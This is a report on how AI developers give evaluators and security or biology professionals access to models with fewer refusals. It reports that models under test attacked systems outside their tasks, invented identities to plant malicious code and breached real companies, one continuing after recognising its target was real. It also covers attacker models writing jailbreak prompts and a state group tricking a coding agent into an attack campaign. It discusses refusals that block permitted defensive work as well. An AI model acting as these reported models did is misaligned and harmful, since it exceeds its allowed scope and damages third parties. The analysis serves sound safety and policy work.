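The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it couldn't reach real systems. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The Next Web gives a higher overall rate of 29.2 per cent, so the two reports may cover different sets of runs. In some runs, Astra invented identities to win the trust of software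 developers, then tried to get malicious code into their project.

Nobody had asked Astra for these attacks. The institute was measuring what the model does by itself, and an active classifier could have ended some runs before the institute saw how far Astra would take the attacks.

The institute also repeated its tests of whether a model will help with AI safety research. It found very few refusals and no sabotage, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often refused similar tasks a year earlier. Evaluators may therefore have little need for a helpful-only version of Astra for this type of work.

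For some tests, evaluators need the safeguards on. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with details such as classifier scores and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for ways around these safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of unusually deep access.

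### Access levels and the EU Code

To give evaluators, companies and regulators common terms for such arrangements, Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model by how much of its inner workings the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets limited information about the model's internal calculations and can train the model on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change the internals.

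Access to a helpful-only model, or to a model with its classifiers disabled, counts as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. Access to a model that complies with every request can therefore rank lowest on the scale, which measures depth of technical access and not how much harm a user could do with the model.

The paper combines this scale with how much the company discloses about the model and proposes three levels.

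| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Standard in the EU Code, on the paper's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, earlier snapshots, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus training on the evaluator's data, the probabilities of output words, and classifier responses | Substantial | State of the art |
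| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full access to internal activity and to the classifiers | Comprehensive | More innovative than the state of the art |

AL2 would offer an analyst two further ways around refusals. She could train the model herself to comply, at the risk of introducing the defects described earlier. She could also use the model's word probabilities to estimate how likely it is to write a particular pathway, without requesting hundreds of lists, though she would have to think of the pathway first.

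The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues write that Measure 3.5 includes access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, but that it concerns monitoring after a model's release. They infer that evaluators probably need the same versions before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. The inference is reasonable, but a company could dispute it. Because "fewest" is relative, a company could also arguably comply by providing its least restricted version, even if that version still refuses many requests.

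An earlier draft would have required companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. Bowen and colleagues welcomed this but warned that later drafts might drop it.

The Code is more definite about time and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues include this minimum in AL1. Companies have often allowed much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The UK institute ran out of time for some of its planned tests of how easily people can monitor Astra.

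By this measure, evaluators with a helpful-only model can still fall short of AL1. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### Whether the access serves brainstorming

Developers and institutes describe this access as a way to measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. These accounts don't describe evaluators using a helpful-only model to draw up a threat model. An evaluator who has one can presumably ask it for a list of threats, but it is not clear from NIST's announcement or OpenAI's card whether any institute does. The announcement also doesn't explain how CAISI develops its threat models. The UK institute based at least one scenario, its supply-chain test, on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

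OpenAI gives more detail about its own process, which relies on people. For biology at the High level, the company developed three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It is preparing four more for the Critical level and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity experts to refine its threat models. OpenAI doesn't mention using a language model to propose scenarios. It keeps the scenarios private because they could help attackers, so most people can't check how well they cover the possible threats. It has shown the first three to some trusted outsiders for comment.

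In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could raise a state's second-tier biological weapons programme to the level of the best. The company admits that it had a limited understanding of who such actors are and which abilities they need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. These difficulties with threat modelling had little to do with refusals. A helpful-only model might suggest possibilities, but it could not confirm them.

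OpenAI uses models to generate harmful material for its safeguard tests. It instructs attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write prompts that get past the refusals of its other models. The card doesn't describe GPT-Red as helpful-only, but it has to be willing to write attacks. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the model under attack. It found new ways to get help with computer attacks, which OpenAI then worked to block. This is a kind of brainstorming, but it looks for different ways to ask for something harmful, while the hospital analyst needs different ways harm could happen.

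In one of SecureBio's tests, which is closer to her task, the model must devise a strategy for evading biological screening. Astra's helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks for both the strategy and its success in the test, although expert reviewers doubted it would be efficient or reliable in practice. A defender could use such an answer to learn where screening is weak. But SecureBio had already chosen the harm and the obstacle, so the model only had to work out one pathway.

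Time also limits what evaluators can do with new ideas. A model can produce hundreds of pathways in an afternoon, but a week is rarely long enough to sort them, find the hardest step in each and build tests. An evaluator who discovers a serious pathway on the third day may have to leave it for the next model's evaluation.

She could avoid this by brainstorming with a helpful-only version of the previous model before the new one arrives. The developer would have to keep that version available, which Charnock and colleagues already favour so that others can repeat published evaluations. The older model might miss some pathways the new one would propose, but she would have tests for the rest ready on the first day.

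## Verified access for outside security and biology professionals

Most defenders work for neither a developer nor a government institute, so they have little chance of getting a helpful-only model. They can instead apply for verified access, where models refuse less often for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In the cyber defence competition, students who claimed authorization in their prompts did not get fewer refusals. An application lets the developer check such a claim, which a model can't do.

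OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies verified access on the grounds that attackers and defenders use many of the same cyber capabilities, so the risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

### How the programmes work

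Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the company's scheme as it stood in early December. All applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they have protections such as multi-factor authentication, which make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account.

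OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak Access. In late November, OpenAI required individual applicants to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
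| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, writing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorized attacks, writing working exploits |

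The higher tiers require more evidence. For Red Team Access, a testing firm might show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions in December.

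Approved users also agree to let Anthropic keep their data and monitor it for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. This could be awkward for the hospital analyst, whose conversations would describe a hospital's weak points in detail.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to pass their access on to customers. Both companies can withdraw access. OpenAI concedes in its Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

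An honest applicant may still be denied access. According to the October version of Anthropic's article, the company considers whether it can confirm an organisation's identity and whether anyone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### What approval changes

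OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports how much each kind of access affected refusals in an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
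| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

According to the same post, Daybreak Blue removed the external safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. This raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's own refusals must have been stopping almost everything in the test. OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to reduce those refusals.

The test consists of work that OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red, so these figures probably understate how often Blue completes ordinary tasks such as malware analysis. OpenAI gives no completion rates for those tasks. The test is also weak evidence about brainstorming, because one of the published examples is a request for full code, while the hospital analyst mostly wants names and outlines.

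GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up because, according to OpenAI, its reports were shorter and less detailed. An analyst who needs enough detail to judge whether a pathway is plausible may prefer the ordinary model, if it doesn't refuse.

By late November, Blue users also had to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had reduced refusals under Blue, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the GPT-6.2 models kept their standard safeguards, and only Red users got fewer refusals from them. OpenAI was working on reducing refusals for Blue users of Astra.

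A verified user can also get ordinary refusals because nobody has switched the new access on. In OpenAI's Codex app, the Daybreak setting is off by default. On most of Anthropic's products for organisations, an administrator must assign access to particular staff or workspaces. Two colleagues at the same approved company could therefore get different answers to the same prompt.

### Whether threat modelling is a listed use

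OpenAI lists threat modelling both among the defensive work that Daybreak supports and among the uses of ordinary models with standard safeguards. Anthropic's October article also listed it among what any user could do without verification. The December version omits it and gives only reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts as examples. Anthropic announced no policy change in that version, so the omission may just be editing.

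A refusal to help with ordinary threat modelling would therefore count as over-refusal, at least at OpenAI. But OpenAI lists this standard use under secure software development, where a team looks for threats to an application it is building. The hospital analyst's request is further from that, and it involves a ransom and harm to patients, which come close to two things Anthropic prohibits, extortion and physical damage. Those rules are presumably meant for people carrying out such acts, but a classifier could easily flag someone who is only listing them.

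The rules on whose systems a user may work on also fit her work badly. If she were studying a real hospital with its permission, she would meet OpenAI's condition, but Anthropic would probably treat the hospital as a customer and require a separate approval. If she invented the hospital for an evaluation, there would be no owner to give permission. She would do well to describe this use in her application instead of assuming that "security work" includes it.

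### One model under two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same arrangement for their successors. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes.

When a safety classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) names Opus 5 as that model in August. Opus 5 came out in July, so an older model must have filled this role when Fable 5 launched in June.

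Rerouting is better for an analyst than a block because she still gets an answer, but the answer comes from a model that knows less about the subject. In the selection formula, cᵢ stays above zero for the flagged class, while pᵢ becomes the weaker model's. The weaker model may also refuse. She should therefore log a rerouted request as a partial gap, even if the answer looks complete.

At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. It explained in August that its classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. This margin was extremely wide at launch. To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, spelled out harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut the rerouting of biology requests by about 85 per cent.

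The new classifier would reroute about 150 of every 1,000 requests that the old one rerouted. Anthropic does not report how many of the requests still being rerouted come from legitimate users. It admits that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. A biosecurity analyst would often ask about those subjects.

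In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described the company's cyber programme as one for Opus and Sonnet. In October, Anthropic added Mythos models to all three tiers. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply for access to Mythos and expect a decision in about two days.

Verified analysts could measure part of the skew in their lists by running the comparison proposed earlier with Mythos 5.1 in place of a helpful-only version and Fable 5.1 as the restricted one. Because both use the same underlying model, a consistent difference between their lists should come from the safeguards. The comparison would miss anything the model itself has learned to refuse, since that would be absent from both lists.

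### Biology has its own programmes

Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier of its cyber security programme. Its separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

OpenAI offers several routes to verified access for biology work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use its general models. OpenAI also has a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for more specialised work. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released it in April to selected enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further scheme for government partners and vetted developers of tools against biological threats.

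The application form lists biosafety and biosecurity among the approved uses, but not threat modelling. A biosecurity team could reasonably argue that listing ways somebody might misuse a pathogen is biosecurity work. It would still have to mention that work in its application, because OpenAI permits only the activities described there.

The applicant must also have controls against misuse by its own staff, including a named person who oversees access, and must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These conditions suit a university or a company. The form has nothing comparable to Daybreak Blue for a biosecurity researcher who works alone.

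OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one academic accepts the need for safeguards but complains of blanket refusals for ordinary biomedical research, and worries that trusted access will favour selected institutions over scientists in countries such as Brazil.

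### What security professionals reported

In *Cyber blocks*, a post on Cursor's forum from around June 2026, a developer of security applications complained that Anthropic's safeguards were stopping most prompts to Opus 4.8. Cursor is a code editor that runs several companies' models. Anthropic's application form referred Cursor users back to Cursor, where the developer found no way to apply. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that verification was coming and that enterprise teams would get it first. By December Anthropic was accepting applications through third-party platforms, which could send their users an enrolment link.

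AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter considers the block correct and suggests that published work, such as named vulnerabilities or conference talks, may help an application. If so, a capable defender who has published nothing might wait longer.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders, including some who had already passed the access checks, were getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had met "persistent refusals" with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved users, and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the remedy.

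OpenAI's own test supports this complaint, since GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than two requests in five. One of them, which the newer model complied with, asked for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. A defender might want this tool to check whether the company's monitoring would notice such a theft, but a thief would ask for the same tool.

Some defenders have turned to open-weight models they run themselves. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses Hugging Face's response to the July break-in as his main example. After the refusal, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco does not mention whether Hugging Face had verified access, so the case is not evidence that verification fails.

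He argues that most security teams couldn't have switched as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models. They should therefore choose a fallback before an emergency. He thinks the leading closed models were, until recently, enough better than open-weight models to justify the refusals, but open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* goes further and rates GLM-5.2 as equal to Mythos on benchmarks, but doesn't name the benchmarks. An analyst shouldn't rely on that comparison for brainstorming, where a model's knowledge of obscure pathways matters more than its overall score.

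Anthropic tells approved users that they may still see refusals and blocks for permitted work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI gives a similar warning, even for Daybreak Red, and asks users to report clearly defensive requests that it blocks by mistake.

These accounts are all testimony, and none reports how many requests went through. People whose work a model has blocked are also more likely to write about it than people who got an answer. Bianco recommends that security teams track their refusal rates. If enough of them published the results, with the tier and model for each refusal, readers could tell how common the problem is among verified users.

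### Judging the request instead of the person

A developer could also use only the content of a request to decide whether to refuse it, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two prompts that asked for identical actions but had different introductions, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. Since attackers can write whatever introduction they like, Linder and colleagues want the decision to rest on the technical substance of the request.

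They worked with security practitioners to settle on five parameters, and rate each request on all of them.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would do | None to full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could cause | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Non-expert to expert |
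| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

Two of their example requests are about how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. Under the framework, the Windows request is low risk, simple and quite common, since many ordinary programs start this way, while the Cisco request is medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

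The developer then turns the ratings into a decision, for instance with a decision tree. The strictest tree in the paper uses only two parameters and allows a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Other trees use all five. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any one policy because the right choice depends on how much risk a developer will accept.

They did not rate a request for attack routes, but their definitions are clear enough for a rough estimate. The right-hand column shows how the ratings might change if the hospital analyst then asked for working code.

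| Parameter | Twenty ways to disrupt the hospital, in outline | Working code for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | High | High |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice to practitioner | Practitioner to expert |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate to significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Occasional | Quite uncommon |

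Under the strictest tree, both requests would be refused, because a hospital attack could kill people and nothing else in the ratings can outweigh that. Refusals would also tend to increase with the severity of the harm, and this kind of skew removes the most severe pathways from a list. A tree that gave more weight to contribution could allow the outline but not the code. For harm brainstorming, the choice of tree therefore matters at least as much as the decision to judge content.

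The framework can also catch dangerous requests that look routine. In one example, someone asks a model to update a hospital's backup power system and set a testing schedule. They then ask it to delay the switch to emergency power unless a particular user is still active in the hospital's directory. The request contains no attack terminology, but Linder and colleagues rate it as very high risk because it could kill people.

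Developers would need an automatic way to produce the ratings, which Linder and colleagues leave to future work. Experts also disagree on some ratings, especially on how often legitimate users make a request. Because each prompt is rated separately, an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. For example, twenty questions about a hospital could each be rated as minimal but together produce an attack plan.

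Under a content-based policy, the analyst and the gang also get the same answer to the same prompt. Unless the developer knows something about the user, it has to either give both of them the outline or refuse both. Linder and colleagues accept this and suggest combining content-based rules with user checks, with more permissive rules for users who have passed stronger checks.

Information about the user can also reveal danger that isn't apparent from the prompt. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes biology researchers who got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them, though it does not know whether they meant harm. A policy of ignoring stated purposes would have made the disguise pointless, but it would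 not have revealed where the researchers were.

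## Who should receive models with fewer refusals

A developer can verify the hospital analyst's identity, but that doesn't settle whether people in her job should get a model that refuses less. Few people dispute that developers need such models for their own safety tests, but there is disagreement about who else should have them.

### How far access should reach

The narrowest position limits access to developers and governments. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about using access to AI to favour cyber defenders, treats this as the extreme form of its strictest approach, "Deny by Default". It reserves that approach for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give any user a state's advantage in cyberattacks. For medium-risk capabilities it recommends checking users and giving some defenders priority, and for low-risk ones it accepts open release.

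AISI, a UK government institute, tests models with some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute has to find out what a model can do, including whether somebody could misuse it for cyberattacks, before the public is exposed to the risk.

Others want access for evaluators outside government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists helpful-only models and versions with reduced safeguards among what third parties may need, and notes that developers still decide who gets them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) asks for evaluators to get the same access as the developer's senior staff doing similar work. The developer and evaluator would agree on this access before the review starts, so that the developer can't easily reduce it when the evaluator finds something worrying. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),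 wants the US Congress to fund access for independent evaluators. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, he also suggests controlled access to models highly capable in cyber security.

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for probing models in good faith. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024. A safe harbour would let researchers try to get past a model's refusals, but it wouldn't give them a model with fewer refusals. It would therefore help someone testing safeguards more than someone who needs a list of pathways to harm.

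OpenAI and Anthropic extend access to verified professionals, and Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a general scheme for this. When the danger of a request depends on who is asking, the model would answer only users who hold a credential for that category of content. For the most capable systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly proposes logged, revocable access based on legitimate need, and it opposes releasing these systems for anyone to download.

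Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is at the other end of the debate. In OpenAI's *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), he calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in who gets access. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, sees the July break-in at Hugging Face as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Neither remark demands that every model be open. But releasing open weights is the only way to reach every defender without checking who they are, and it also gives every attacker access.

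### Whether refusals favour attackers

The usual argument for wider access is that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid refusals by using models without safety training, while defenders who rely on ordinary models get worse tools. They expect this to matter more as defenders hand work to AI agents. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent may give up and report that it has finished.

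Bianco adds that attackers can choose a model with few safeguards instead of breaking the safeguards on another. He writes that after AI companies banned some state-sponsored groups, the groups moved their research to models they ran themselves.

Hugging Face is the standard example on the defenders' side. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the safeguards on leading models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in, so the company apparently had no verified access there at the time. But Hugging Face hasn't named the model that refused, and it may have come from another developer. Running its own model also meant that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains. Some defenders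 would want to keep such data on their own systems even if a commercial model never refused.

The main reply is that the strongest closed models can still do things that freely available ones can't. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that China's Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
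|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ended with the attacker's own code running, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The assessors tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off. With those safeguards on, a criminal using the public versions would presumably get worse results than those in the right-hand column. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the gap real but narrowing, so this reply could stop being valid.

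Attackers have also gone to some trouble to use a closed model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a campaign against about thirty organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. The group presumably thought Claude was worth the trouble, although open-weight models have improved since. The deception is also a reason to check users' identities.

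All of this evidence concerns working attacks. It doesn't show that closed models are better at naming or outlining harm pathways, and some open-weight models already answer most questions of that kind. If a gang can get a decent list from a model it downloaded, refusing to give the analyst the same list does little to protect the hospital. The reply is therefore a much stronger reason for caution about working instructions than about lists.

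### What happened when defenders got a model first

Developers can also try to help defenders by giving them a strong model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American participants with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude.

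The participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer to fix them. Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures backfired by alerting attackers to the flaws. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent before the launch. Most of the drop was in flaws that attackers were already using when the firm disclosed them.

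This is limited good news for early access, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited halves even though no attack was prevented. Mosk's results are better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that they stopped attacks. They also don't isolate the effect of fewer refusals, because the participants' model was more capable as well as less likely to refuse. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of writing exploits, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time.

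### Whether outside evaluators can be trusted

The case for using evaluators from outside the company is that they bring different expertise and methods and have less reason than insiders to want a good result. Charnock and colleagues expect the different expertise and methods to expose blind spots and reduce the chance that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. If outside evaluators keep access to a model after its release, others can repeat their tests, and the developer can't choose which runs the public sees.

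Charnock and colleagues accept that this carries risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. An honest one could leak what it has learned about a classifier's weak points, or carry one company's secrets to another that it also works for.

They propose borrowing precautions from other industries. The evaluator works through an interface that does not expose the model's weights, using a temporary account with only the access the job requires. Audit trails record what the evaluator did, and non-disclosure agreements give the company a legal remedy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds automatic detection of unusual activity, which could reveal an evaluator who goes beyond the agreed review or misuses permitted access.

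These precautions protect the model better than they protect its output. Someone who can't copy the weights can still copy a list of twenty ways to disrupt a hospital, and the log will record only that she requested it, which is a normal part of her job. To prevent misuse of these lists, the company has to rely mostly on choosing trustworthy people and on the threat of legal action. That may be enough, since banks and hospitals already let auditors see material that would be useful to a criminal.

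Limiting access to what the job requires is also difficult when the job is brainstorming. The analyst asks for a list because she doesn't know which pathways matter, so she can't say in advance which subjects the model will need to discuss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that overly strict terms can stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, which brainstorming is meant to produce. It would make more sense to restrict how much detail she can get, or which tools the model can use, than which subjects she can ask about.

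Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which a developer may not have just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and one person to coordinate each evaluation.

### The 2026 incidents and containment

In July 2026, several developers and evaluators reported that models under test had reached real systems. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that nobody should have versions with fewer safeguards.

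Reduced safeguards contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the models involved had reduced cyber refusals and ran without the classifiers it uses in its products. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims those classifiers would have flagged the test as high-risk. When OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and software from its coding product, preliminary results showed that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could drop to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level.

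That large drop came from the instructions and software, so it doesn't show what restoring refusals alone would have done. OpenAI also names other causes, including impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its public products are safe, but it probably wouldn't have published these figures if it only wanted to blame the missing safeguards.

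Woodward and Rogoyski read the incident as a containment failure. The operators told the models to find ways through computer systems and didn't reliably enforce any boundary.

OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators also had trouble. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and deliberately left internet access on, without telling the agents exactly how they could use it. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. At Irregular, a security testing company, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The invented target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked.

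Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in or around an outside evaluator's environment. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that one model continued after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

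The trouble arose at two leading developers, a government institute, and a specialist company, all of which have among the strongest claims to this access. None of them meant any harm, so stricter vetting would not have helped. Leaving the safeguards on would not solve the problem either, because a classifier would block any test it flagged as dangerous. Evaluators need a test environment that contains the model even when it tries to leave. AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra is one example.

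OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses evaluators' requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. If the new terms require expensive containment, small evaluators will find them hardest to meet. But an evaluator who wants a list of pathways to harm doesn't need an agent with tools. A model that can only write text to a person can't break into anything by itself, so these incidents are very weak evidence against giving evaluators access for brainstorming.

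### Small teams, academics and other countries

Any system that selects users will favour those who are easy to recognise. Anthropic started Glasswing with large technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 unnamed organisations that maintain critical software. It then added about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

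Independent researchers who find flaws and sell them to software companies received no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had previously worked only on the participants' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, where they weren't competing with the new model. This arguably helped everyone else's security, though the researchers may not have wanted to switch.

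The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* makes the fairness argument on behalf of volunteers who maintain open-source software. They keep much of the world's infrastructure running but rarely have security budgets, so the foundation wants the best tools spread evenly and not reserved for organisations with "the cash and the headcount". Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Free use makes the models more affordable, but maintainers still need to be granted access.

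Similarly, a hospital is a likely target but may not have the security staff to qualify for a powerful model or use it safely. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. In another of its schemes, a government or developer keeps a highly capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences as a service.

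A provider could offer brainstorming in the same way. The hospital would describe its network and receive a list of pathways without having direct access to the model. It would have to trust the provider with a detailed account of its weak points, and the provider would have to mark anything it held back so that the hospital knew where the list was incomplete.

Wybitul estimates that identity checks for individuals cost under $2 per user. Checking credentials is harder, because he would require something like a biosafety certificate for the riskiest biology questions, and not every country issues one. He admits that this could exclude legitimate researchers and proposes approving them manually in the meantime. He also acknowledges that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance.

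Wybitul argues that verification can't leave legitimate users worse off if developers require it only for requests that models would otherwise refuse. That is true under that condition, but he also wants to restrict some questions that models now answer, since an attacker can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones. He estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests. Most users would never notice such a rule, but an unverified virologist would run into it constantly.

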